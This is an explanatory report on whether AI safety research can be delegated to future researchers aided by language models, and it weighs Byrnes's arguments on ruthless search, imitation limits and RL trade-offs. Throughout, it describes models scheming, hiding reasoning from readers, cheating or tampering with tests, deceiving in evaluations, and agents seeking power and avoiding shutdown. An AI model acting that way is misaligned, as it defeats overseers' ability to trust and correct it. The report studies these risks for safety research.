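# Whether AI safety research can be left to successors aided by language models

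## The argument for leaving safety research to later people and their AI systems

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, especially unintended harm. Part of it concerns AI agents that do not exist yet, which would be so capable that people could no longer correct them once something had gone wrong. The argument for putting that part off is that AI systems may be very good at research within some years, and whoever has them will be better placed to solve the problem than anyone is now. On this view, which this report calls the delegation argument, people today can leave the problem to their successors, meaning the people who work on AI safety later and the much better AI systems that help them.

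Critics reply that the help will be modest, that whatever makes AI systems powerful enough to help will also make them unsafe, or that the help will come too late or go to other work. These replies challenge different parts of the argument, so we first need to define a few terms and separate those parts.

### Language models, agents and goals

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that developers first train to predict human text and then usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The prediction stage is a kind of imitation learning, because the system learns to produce what humans produced in the same situation. The later stage increasingly uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers reward outcomes regardless of the behaviour that led to them.

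An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions. A language model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and lets it run. For instance, it might repair a program by reading files, running tests and changing code until the tests pass. Some agents are not language models, such as AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers can reward only what they can measure. A system rewarded whenever its programs pass their tests may learn to write correct programs, or to tamper with the tests.

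That is a nuisance in a weak system, but Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects much worse from a strong one. He explains why in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI that is far better than humans at figuring things out in essentially every domain. An AI that can found a company and run it for years, or invent a new science, can't be choosing its actions at random. Byrnes allows two explanations for how it finds the ones that work: it copies what skilled humans would do, or it searches for whatever actions bring about some outcome. Such a search gives no weight to anything outside its objective. If the search is hard enough, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to drug the human by force, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". For almost any objective, an agent also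 does better with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off. If people can still correct it, it does better by scheming, which is researchers' term for covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

Byrnes accepts ruthless search in chess or chip design but worries about it in open-ended action in the world. Many of his readers dispute even that, pointing out that humans pursue goals too and mostly are not ruthless. Byrnes credits human social instincts, which he says nobody yet knows how to build into an AI. Defenders of delegation don't need to settle this dispute. They can grant that some future agents would be very dangerous and still say that the work of dealing with them should be left to successors.

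### The six premises

Here is the argument with its parts exposed.

1. **Safety.** Advanced language models will be safe.
2. **Usefulness.** They will be transformative for research.
3. **Timing.** They will be both before dangerous agents arrive, with enough time left to use them.
4. **Checking.** Successors will be able to tell good safety research from bad.
5. **Allocation.** Successors will spend the new capacity on safety.
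6. **Redundancy.** Safety work done today adds little to what successors will do.
7. **Conclusion.** Therefore people today need not work on the problem of dangerous agents.

This is a reconstruction from positions that different people hold. None of the people quoted below asserts all six premises.

"Transformative" is a demanding word. It means that language models can do most of the research themselves, so that the field advances many times faster. The alternative is that they are moderately useful: a productivity aid comparable to earlier research tools, with people still doing the work that sets the pace. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how far apart these are. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does that share *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

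$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If AI did half of a project's work instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI did 90% of it instantly, the project would go at most ten times as fast. So an AI system can be extremely good at a large part of research and still leave the field moving at a human pace, if the remaining part is slow and the rest can't proceed without it.

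The Timing premise concerns the window between AI becoming able to do much of safety research and the arrival of agents too dangerous to correct. How long the window must be depends on Usefulness. A year's work takes about a week if the field moves fifty times faster, but six months if it moves twice as fast.

The conclusion needs every premise. If Safety fails, the AI helpers are themselves dangerous agents, and there is nobody left to delegate to. If Usefulness fails, successors work as slowly as people do now, and they have lost the years in between. If Timing fails, the help exists, but time runs out before it has done much. If Checking fails, successors have many proposals for controlling a dangerous agent but no way to pick out one that works. If Allocation fails, the new researchers work on making AI more capable or on selling it. If only Redundancy fails, successors have safe, highly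 capable help and enough time, but they can succeed only by starting from methods and test cases that somebody has already prepared, so today's work still matters a great deal.

Since the argument needs all six premises to be true, moderate doubts about each add up. Somebody who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together about a 26% chance (0.8 to the sixth power). At 90% each, the figure is 53%. The 80% and 90% are illustrations, not measurements. Multiplying them is valid only because each estimate assumes the earlier premises are true. Multiplying six separate estimates would give too low a figure if the premises tend to be true together, and too high a figure if the truth of one makes another less likely, as may well be the case with Safety and Usefulness.

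### Stop, shift or plan

Supporters of the argument can mean different things by it. They may mean that researchers should stop safety work on dangerous agents now. They may mean that funders and researchers should save money and train people now, then spend heavily once AI systems are good at helping with the research. Or they may mean only that safety researchers should plan to use AI help.

Stopping safety research now looks wise only if all six premises are very likely to hold together. A 50% chance is not enough. If they all hold, successors will solve the problem whatever people do today, so the decision matters almost entirely in the cases where the argument fails. In those cases, today's work may be a large part of all the safety work ever done.

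Stopping safety research now may also make the argument's own premises false. The argument assumes that language models will be safe (Safety) and that successors will be able to check what the models produce (Checking). Language models are not safe by nature. If they turn out safe, it will be in good part because people worked to make them so, and the tools for checking their output depend on similar work. Anyone who relies on Safety and Checking is therefore assuming that present-day safety work will continue, at least on language models.

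Saving money for later safety research helps mostly in intermediate cases, where the AI help is powerful but the time available is short, or where successors have to compete for computing power and money in the right hands would buy it. If successors have abundant research capacity and everyone is keen to use it for safety, a saved dollar adds very little, so better AI help does not always strengthen the case for saving. The case for shifting resources therefore depends on Usefulness being roughly true and Allocation being doubtful.

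Planning to use AI help requires much less than either. The help only has to be of some use, and people have to be able to check a fair part of it. This conclusion holds even if language models never become more than a productivity aid.

### Which danger successors would inherit

"Dangerous agents" could mean two kinds of AI, and the premises are not equally strong for both. The first is more capable language-model agents, descendants of today's systems with more reinforcement learning and longer tasks. The second is agents built on a new paradigm, a fundamentally different way of building AI that might replace language models. Byrnes expects the new paradigm, but in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he guesses that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree and see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

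If the danger is a better language model, the systems helping with safety research will be of the same kind as the threat. This helps the research, since what successors learn about this year's model probably applies in part to next year's. But it is a problem for safety, because the argument then depends on a period when language models can already do most of alignment research but are not yet capable or ill-disposed enough to be dangerous. Whether there will be such a period, and how long it would last, are open questions.

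If dangerous AI comes from a new paradigm, the language models helping with safety research can in principle stay harmless however dangerous the new system gets, because the two work differently. But less of the safety research done on language models would apply to the new system. Tests of behaviour can run on any system that takes inputs and gives outputs, whereas a method that reads a model's written reasoning is useless on a system that writes none. The time available for the research is also harder to predict, because it ends when someone thinks of the new paradigm, and language models that are good at research may help them do so sooner.

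### Where the argument comes from

The idea of handing alignment research to AI goes back at least to 2022, when Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In software start-ups, the term means the smallest version of a product that does the job. Leike's version was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He reasoned that humans might be able to build this even if they couldn't solve the whole alignment problem unaided. The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things in parallel. It also wouldn't need access to the open internet or have to reveal all the information it had. He also thought that judging an alignment idea is often easier than coming up with one, which is roughly the Checking premise.

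Leike, who devised the proposal, acknowledged a weakness that casts doubt on Timing. Much of the daily work in alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that could do alignment research might already be automating machine-learning research, and AI progress could outpace alignment progress.

In July 2023 OpenAI adopted the proposal as a corporate programme. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced that they would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that carries out alignment research with little human direction, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They gave themselves four years and, nominally, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured. They reasoned that humans won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves,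 so AI would have to help evaluate AI. They also planned to search automatically for bad behaviour, and to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether their methods detected the misalignment. According to a footnote, solving the problem included producing evidence that would convince the machine-learning and safety communities. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the podcast's host summed up the plan as figuring out how to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher, then using it to solve the rest. People have to do the first step, and OpenAI was hiring for it.

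A comment from early 2026 comes closer to arguing for delegation itself. Replying to Byrnes under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a reader supposed that advanced language models help people discover a new paradigm whose RL agents are ruthless. The reader argued that people will then also have "relatively harmless but still very powerful" language models to do safety work on those agents. The reader mostly assumed Safety, Usefulness and Timing, but was less sure of Allocation, conceding that commercial incentives might push companies to scale up the frightening agents without enough safety work. Byrnes answered that capable humans could do that work today and mostly choose not to. The reader did not address Checking or Redundancy, or propose that anyone stop working.

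The pseudonymous forum writer 307th also argues that language models can converse, and have absorbed human knowledge and values, long before they are capable enough to take over. They gain that understanding before they form strong drives of their own, so people can ask them for help during the alignment process. Their need for computing power also limits how fast development can go. This is a decent defence of both Safety and Timing, but it applies to language models and not to a new paradigm, which might develop quickly or produce systems that can't converse.

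Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, remains the best-known optimist. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls that nobody could be sure in advance that alignment would survive the growth of reinforcement learning, and that early models trained with a lot of it behaved worryingly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed its test cases, and OpenAI's o1 often deceived in evaluations. He now thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable, and still hopes to give much of it to an automated researcher. But he told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that people have to keep doing the work, because "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." Some of that work now involves testing this delegation. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had set Claude to train other models autonomously to do better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures, but warned that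 measuring whether alignment research has succeeded is "enormously challenging."

The people with the most developed versions of this idea all think that delegating safety research requires preparation, and stopping the research now would cut that preparation short.

### Where the objections land

The main objection is to Usefulness. Byrnes expects language models to help researchers find the next paradigm, but in *Foom & Doom 1* he puts them in the same category as PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks), the paper server arXiv, and Google, which are useful to researchers but don't do the research. His reason is that current AI systems cannot carry out an ambitious project by themselves. They do pieces of it, and humans have to keep assigning the next task and keep the project on course. He thinks better training and better software around the models will never change this.

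If Byrnes is right, the timing premise fails because no large speedup would arrive. The redundancy premise also fails, because a successor who works at perhaps twice today's speed cannot quickly make up for years of neglect. The objection therefore seriously weakens the case for stopping, without claiming that language models are dangerous. "Never" is a strong word, though, and Byrnes says outright that he doesn't argue for it in that essay and could be wrong. Anthropic's use of Claude to run training experiments already goes somewhat beyond what a software library does, but it doesn't show that Claude can set the direction of a field, which is the part of research that Byrnes's comparison is about.

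In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Abram Demski reported that he found the best models of the day much more helpful with programming than with technical alignment research. Bad code eventually works if the user keeps pointing out the faults. He feared that language models would speed up work on AI capabilities without speeding up safety work to match. Those models are long out of date, but the worry doesn't depend on them. It challenges Timing, because faster capabilities work would bring the dangerous agents sooner, and Usefulness, because the argument needs the models to help with safety research in particular. Allocation faces a different challenge, which is that the people in charge will have good tools for safety research but use them for something else.

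Critics respond to Checking by saying that an argument about alignment can convince every reviewer and still be wrong, and that training a model to please reviewers will produce more such arguments. They also reject Redundancy, saying that successors will have only the tools and the record of failed attempts that their predecessors leave them.

Of the argument's premises, safety seems to be the one that present experience supports best. An Anthropic researcher writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", and *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly says that models have become more aligned as they became more capable. But the first still describes alignment as hard and unsolved, as its title states, and the second adds that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Whether good behaviour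 now can be used to predict future behaviour depends partly on how training produces it. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are hopeful about this, but Byrnes explains in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) why he is not.

The most awkward objection to the delegation argument concerns Safety and Usefulness together. Byrnes thinks that language models are fairly harmless today because they get nearly all of their abilities from imitating humans, and that for the same reason they will never get far beyond what humans already know. If developers find a way past that limit, he says, they will do it by having the models search for whatever achieves an objective, and the models will no longer be harmless. On this account, each premise can be true at different times or of different systems, but the argument fails because it needs both to be true of the same system at once.

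## What training methods imply about safety and usefulness

Byrnes objects that no language model will be both safe and transformative. Whether he is right depends on where these models get their abilities, so we need to go through their training in order.

### How copying text produces both manners and skill

Training starts with a neural network whose adjustable numbers, its weights, are random. Developers feed it human text and have it give a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. They then nudge the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, they look for weights that make

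$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

as small as possible, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Once the network predicts well, anyone can run it forward by picking a token according to its probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating.

A network trained to predict human text can learn to act skillfully and decently, even though nothing in the training procedure refers to skill or decency. Human text includes correct proofs and working programs, and a network that gives high probability to the next line of a correct proof will also tend to write correct lines when it generates text. Similarly, if people in the training text mostly help when asked, the network mostly helps too.

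If "a" comes next in the training text, a language model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", and he thinks people forget how strange it is. In people, unlike in language models, desires come between observing a behavior and adopting it. Someone who watches a skateboarder learns what skateboarding looks like, but whether she takes it up depends on what she wants, and she is more likely to if she admires the skateboarder than if she despises him.

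The copying is imperfect because the training text includes fiction and dumps of raw data, and because a model can generalise from it in ways no person would, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats. A model at this stage, called a base model, is not yet an assistant. In Byrnes's example, a base model given the question "What's the largest island in Indonesia?" continues with more trivia questions, because the text looks like a quiz sheet.

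### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers then apply RL, mostly of two kinds. RL from human feedback (RLHF) mainly makes a model more cooperative. People judge the model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then adjust the language model to score well with it. RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model better at hard problems by rewarding outputs that pass an automatic check, such as a program that passes its tests.

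Byrnes thinks that even after RLHF and RLVR, about 99% of a model's competence comes from imitation. He illustrates this with invented figures for a difficult proof. A random network would write it with probability $10^{-50}$, a base model with probability 0.1%, the same model after RLHF with probability 1%, and after RLVR with probability 30%. Imitation doubles the probability about 156 times, RLHF a little over three times and RLVR about five times. By this count, imitation's share is 95% rather than 99%, but the difference hardly matters.

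This way of counting is a poor measure of usefulness. A model that finds a proof one time in a hundred has little practical use, but after five more doublings it finds the proof nearly one time in three and becomes a research tool. Five doublings could also make a rare bad habit common. Byrnes says that his rule of thumb may stop holding if developers scale RLVR up enough. In 2026, a reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that RL was already a growing part of training, so older papers on where abilities come from might not stay relevant for long.

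Byrnes also explains how he thinks RL affects safety. He sorts a base model's behaviour into genuine niceness, niceness that would turn into treachery given the opportunity, and everything else, such as grumpiness and incoherence. Genuine niceness is far more common than the treacherous kind at first, because nice people on the internet seldom turn out to be plotting. RLHF rewards nice output, which removes the grumpiness and incoherence, but it doesn't change the ratio of genuine to treacherous niceness because the two look the same to whoever gives the rewards. RLVR then selects for success by any means, and *Foom & Doom 2* predicts that this favours treachery.

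Byrnes calls this trade of safety for competence an exchange rate. Early RLVR used buggy tasks that models could pass by cheating, so developers can certainly get a better rate than they did at first. Byrnes doesn't know whether they can avoid losing any safety at all. He calls his diagram "oversimplified", and he supports it with a general argument about RL and some reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated more.

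### The case that such models are safe

The safest language model would be one trained only to imitate. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary. But the models people use are also trained with reinforcement learning, so this argument is not enough to defend leaving safety research to successors aided by them.

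Pope and Belrose defended the safety of AI more broadly in "AI is easy to control" (2023), where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They point out that parents and teachers raise mostly decent people with tools as crude as role models, rewards and punishments, whereas developers can read and edit every weight in a network, control everything it sees, and rerun an experiment with its memory wiped. They also think that training would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, would repurpose the plan's circuitry to improve performance. Pope had earlier argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. According to a reader's summary posted under it, he also argued that improvements in capability have usually fitted well with existing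 alignment methods and will probably continue to.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, Byrnes argues that being able to read a model's weights doesn't mean understanding them. A satisfying explanation of why a model said "apple" instead of "banana" could take decades of work. He also credits human decency mostly to inborn social instincts rather than to parents. People can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, so at least some learning systems don't automatically remove secret desires or plans. He adds that even a cheap and easy method of control wouldn't protect anyone from developers who didn't use it.

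The point about secret desires is meant for brain-like AI, and Byrnes thinks much of Pope and Belrose's essay wouldn't apply to AI of that kind. On AI trained like the language models of 2023, he says that many of the optimistic claims seem plausible to him, that pessimistic ones do too, and that he'll leave the debate to others. This concession helps the delegation argument, which assumes that the helpers will be language models. It helps less now, because training in 2023 meant prediction plus light RLHF, and the concession didn't cover models whose abilities come increasingly from RLVR.

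In an essay of the same year, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini instead defend a particular design, the language agent, which is a language model wrapped in a program that keeps the agent's beliefs, goals and plans in files of ordinary English. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by other researchers. Each inhabitant records what it observes, and the model then picks out and summarises the important memories and writes a plan for the day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, wakes up intending to run in a local election and spends the day canvassing.

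They argue that this design avoids three old problems. First, programmers struggle to write a reward that captures what they want. Researchers once rewarded a robot for the height of a red Lego brick's underside, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to flip the brick over. A programmer can simply tell a language agent to stack the bricks. Second, RL agents confuse means with ends. Agents trained to open chests with keys, in a world where keys were scarce, kept collecting keys when there were plenty. A language agent would know that spare keys are useless. Third, people can read a language agent's files but not a neural network's reasons.

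From this they conclude that language agents should lower our estimate of the probability of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI by roughly a factor of ten. They start from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, which assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. They then try a larger and a smaller reduction.

| Step in the argument for catastrophe | Carlsmith | Larger reduction | Smaller reduction |
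|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that set off power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

So the order-of-magnitude reduction lies between a factor of 200 and a factor of five. These figures only put numbers on the phrases "very substantially" and "moderately", and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they find precise probabilities hard to assign here. The reductions also depend mostly on one assumption, that the English sentences in the files really govern what the agent does. If we give that assumption an 80% chance of being true and return to Carlsmith's 10% if it is false, the risk can't fall below 2%, however safe the agents are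 when the assumption holds.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that the underlying model might have goals of its own. They answer that the model isn't told that its outputs are driving an agent, and that its weights don't change during use, so it would have to leave any long-term scheme in files that people can read. This was reasonable for the agents of 2023, but it is much weaker for a model trained by RL to use tools and complete long tasks, because that training is practice at acting as an agent. When the essay was discussed, a critic pointed out that a language model trained with RLHF to act as an agent could be dangerous. Kirk-Giannini answered that this was a different design, and that the essay claims only that there are safer ways of setting up a language agent. The critic then doubted that developers would keep to the safer design if another one worked better or made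 more money. This doubt bears on the probabilities in the essay, which assumed wide adoption. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had also admitted that language agents might do worse than RL agents on tasks that call for know-how or experiment, which would draw investment towards RL.

### Whether imitation has a ceiling

Byrnes agrees that imitation quickly gives a model a great deal of power. He doubts Usefulness because he thinks imitation won't take a model much beyond what people have already worked out. He asserts this limit in *Foom & Doom 1* without arguing for it.

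He does argue there that some other learning algorithm can do better, because the human brain runs one. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in our genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design, unmodified, invented farming, science and computers without anyone showing them how. This is good evidence that an algorithm for open-ended discovery exists, but it isn't evidence that language models can't make discoveries too. The two approaches might also be combined. A reply to *Foom and Doom 1* predicts that developers of a more brain-like system will add imitation to get results sooner.

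*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues for the ceiling itself. Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean lastingly changing what you understand as you go along. He thinks imitation can copy what a learner does at a given moment but not the process by which it improves. For example, it would be easy to train a network to play like the finished AlphaZero, but much harder to train one, just by showing it moves, to improve from a mediocre player to a champion as AlphaZero did, because AlphaZero improved by changing its weights over a huge number of games. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it would have to reproduce all that change in its temporary internal state.

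To illustrate this, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text from which linear algebra and everything that depends on it have been removed. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks and asked hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that it will fail. Understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. The model has a fixed number of layers in which to build up all of this before it writes its next token. It then starts again at the bottom layer with the same weights, so it still can't understand the textbook or any notes it has written to itself. A human student given the same books would be just as lost on the first day, but her brain changes as she studies, and after some weeks she begins to understand them.

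The best reply in the discussion is that the notes don't have to be as hard as the textbook. RL might train a model to write explanations that its own early layers can process quickly on each new pass. The same commenter agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning. Another reader found Byrnes convincing, but wondered whether a small change to the architecture, letting the first layer see the last layer's output from the previous token, would remove the problem. A third pointed to Sakana AI's work on instantly turning a document into a small update to a model's weights, but Byrnes says this isn't the kind of continual learning he means.

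Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, as Byrnes acknowledges, so his evidence is indirect. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Models fall back on familiar concepts when the work is new enough, and they struggle in private codebases with peculiarities that appear nowhere on the internet. He adds that mathematicians haven't seen them produce useful new conceptual frames, a claim that AI results on open mathematical problems are now testing. This evidence fits the ceiling, but it fits equally well with the view that models are weak at forming new concepts and are gradually improving. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, although the leading researchers Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever expect it to fall short.

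Even if there is a ceiling, it may not be low. The commenter who defended note-taking also argued that AI research could be automated without anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because the field already has mature concepts and plenty of easy improvements left. Much safety work on language models is probably similar. A model that never formed a new concept could still run known tests on each new system and look for failures. But if the dangerous agents come from a new paradigm, the concepts needed to control them may not have been written down yet, in which case language models couldn't help successors with the part of the problem where they most need help.

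### The dilemma

Together, these arguments form the dilemma in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*: language models will stay limited as long as imitation keeps them safe, and will stop being safe once they go beyond human data.

The second half needs support, since there might be a way past human data that doesn't involve ruthless search. In reply to a reader, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress comparable to humanity's, they would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he thinks, their errors would compound until the whole system broke down. So they would have to keep what works, which means selecting by consequences, and the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries. The reader fairly objected that humans also select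 ideas by whether they work, mostly without becoming ruthless, so a system that imitated human inquiry closely enough might do the same. Byrnes responds that imitation copies what people know at each stage, not how they get from one stage to the next, so the ceiling still applies.

Other writers describe similar dilemmas that don't depend on a new paradigm. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024) argues that pure language models are relatively safe because their training does little to push them beyond human level or toward strategic lying. RL aimed at solving hard problems, by contrast, rewards planning ahead. It also rewards a model for its final answer, so the reasoning it writes down along the way no longer has to be its real reasoning. The essay recommends staying with pure language models for now.

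*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) raises a problem that would remain even if RL didn't make models ruthless. Claude now behaves roughly like a certain kind of person. If a robot running Claude is making coffee and a baby is in the way, it won't suggest kicking the baby aside, and it would reject the idea if it came up. But no human text depicts a well-behaved superintelligence. Once the character surpasses human level, it has to judge options that no person has ever described. It will also have been shaped by training on programming and mathematics problems, which nobody would choose as a way to make a being wise.

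One commenter on that essay expects the motivations that developers reward early on to persist as the model grows. Another reply is that developers could aim for aligned safety researchers of about human level and leave superintelligence alone. The dilemma is much weaker against this plan, because Byrnes is talking about systems that go arbitrarily far beyond human data, whereas successors need systems that can do most of what human safety researchers do. That may take only a moderate amount of RL. The dilemma is that more RL makes systems more competent but less safe. It doesn't specify how much RL changes either, so there could still be a level of RL that makes systems competent enough without making them too unsafe.

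### A formula for the trade-off

We can see how much depends on the amounts by working through a toy model. In RLHF, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model strays from what the imitation model would do. Let $p_0(a)$ be the probability that the imitation model takes action $a$, and $r(a)$ the reward for that action. Developers want the probabilities $p(a)$ that maximise

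$$\sum_a p(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the trained model behaves exactly like the imitation model, and it grows as the trained model does things that the imitation model rarely does. The number $\beta$ is the price of straying. The best policy is

$$p^*(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r(a)$ and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $p$ and $p^*$, which is largest when the two are the same.

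Suppose an act has imitation probability 0.001 and earns a reward 1 higher than the only alternative. Training multiplies the odds of the act by $e^{1/\beta}$. Its probability rises only to about 0.3% when $\beta = 1$ and 0.7% when $\beta = 0.5$, but it reaches 13% when $\beta = 0.2$ and about 96% when $\beta = 0.1$. The same act with the same reward can therefore be rare or normal, depending on how strongly developers keep the model close to imitation.

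The formula applies to a clever proof as much as to a way of tampering with the tests, so it captures both sides of the dilemma. If $\beta$ is high, the model stays close to what people do and misses rare insights, while a low $\beta$ lets it find those insights and also the tampering, if tampering is rewarded. An act that is almost impossible under imitation stays unlikely until $\beta$ is very low. If the act starts at Byrnes's probability of $10^{-50}$ and the reward gap is still 1, $\beta$ has to fall below about 0.009 before the act becomes more likely than not.

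It also shows when increasing competence doesn't have to reduce safety. If two acts earn the same reward, training doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities, whatever $\beta$ is. This is Byrnes's claim about RLHF and the two kinds of niceness. Suppose an imitation model solves a task honestly 60% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and fails otherwise. If honest work and cheating both earn 1 and failure earns 0, training at $\beta = 0.1$ almost eliminates failure and leaves about 98% honest work and 2% cheating. If cheating earns 1.5, because it is more reliable or quicker, it rises to about 71%. The extra half point causes this rise, so much depends on whether developers can find and remove such rewards.

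The toy case leaves out several things. It has a fixed list of acts, but a real model writes long sequences of tokens and can learn from its own attempts, so RL may reach results step by step that imitation would almost never produce in one go. It also treats each act separately, but rewarding one kind of behaviour in a language model often changes others. A model that learns to be bad in one respect can become bad in many, as *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* notes. Finally, the toy case assumes that training finds the best policy exactly and that the reward is given. In practice, if developers optimise hard against the learned reward used in RLHF, the model produces meaningless outputs that score well, such as one word repeated many times. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that the penalty therefore stops RLHF from making the model dumber. With a stronger form of RL, which does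 find plans that work, the same penalty would stop the model from getting smarter.

The largest omission is motive. The formula describes what a model does on tasks that developers reward. Two models could have identical probabilities on all of those tasks and still behave quite differently the first time one of them could misbehave without being caught.

### Adding reinforcement learning gradually

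Developers can manage this trade-off by starting from imitation and adding RL gradually, studying each model and fixing the problems they find before adding more. A reader of Byrnes's essay hoped that these intermediate models would have most, but not all, of the dangerous ingredients, so that researchers could develop alignment methods on them while mistakes were still survivable. The same reader found the last step frightening because all the ingredients would come together for the first time, and the earlier methods are most likely to fail at that point.

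Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is optimistic for a related reason. In a comment under *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that even a shift to something like MuZero, an RL system that plans its way through games, would probably be gradual. Developers would use language models as components, and they would have a weak version of the new system before a strong one. He expects RLHF, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) and control methods to carry over. Byrnes finds this baffling because he considers MuZero and language models wildly different for alignment. Greenblatt replies that a gradual change can still make a substantial difference, which seems right. But then we can't infer from gradualness alone that a method that worked at one stage will work at the next.

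The toy model gives the gradual approach some support. An act with imitation probability 0.001 shows up in about one run in eight at $\beta = 0.2$, so testers would probably catch it before it became the norm. Rarer acts give less warning. With the same reward gap, an act that starts at one in a million has a probability of only 0.015% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 2% at $\beta = 0.1$, but 99.8% at $\beta = 0.05$. A series of modest steps can also take a model a long way from human behaviour. If developers treat each trained model as the new starting point and measure the penalty from there, two rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ have exactly the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

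Studying each stage also requires that problems show up in the model's behaviour and reasoning. One commenter on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* would rather reach a given level of ability by using RL to train a weaker language model to reason in words than by using a stronger one that reasons entirely internally, because people can read the words. The essay's author replied that the comparison shouldn't hold ability fixed, because this kind of RL is meant to raise it. Another commenter doubted that the model's thinking happens in the words at all. Proposed remedies include paraphrasing the reasoning as the model produces it, to disrupt any hidden code, and having a separate model reason about safety.

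Models have misbehaved openly enough, in tests and in use, that developers who go slowly will get some warnings. Byrnes worries about what happens when developers act on those warnings. A reward that depends on what people observe can teach either "don't do bad things" or "don't get caught doing bad things", and he expects a strong RL agent to learn the second. If he is right, punishing the failures found at each stage would eventually produce a model that passes the next stage's tests without being any safer. But language models trained with a moderate amount of RL could be safe enough to help with research well before they are strong enough to be dangerous, if he is wrong about them.

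## Whether the help would arrive in time and be used for safety

Even if developers find a way to train language models that are both harmless and very good at research, successors will still need enough time to use them, and somebody will have to set the models to work on safety instead of something more profitable. The time available depends on where the danger comes from. Byrnes expects it to come from a new paradigm, which he thinks would leave people almost no time.

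### From irrelevant to superintelligent in two years

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a new paradigm would need between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. He says the forecasters behind the scenario AI 2027 expect language models to need millions of person-years to cross the same gap. In calendar time, he estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years or less. A single training run might even reach both points in the same week.

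Byrnes uses "impressive" to mean things like helping with alignment research, opening up large new markets or just being visibly intelligent. Language models are already well past that point through imitation, but a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond any human took very little more. Byrnes expects the same of the new paradigm, because anything that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from being impressive. Those obstacles would therefore already be gone by the time it impressed anyone.

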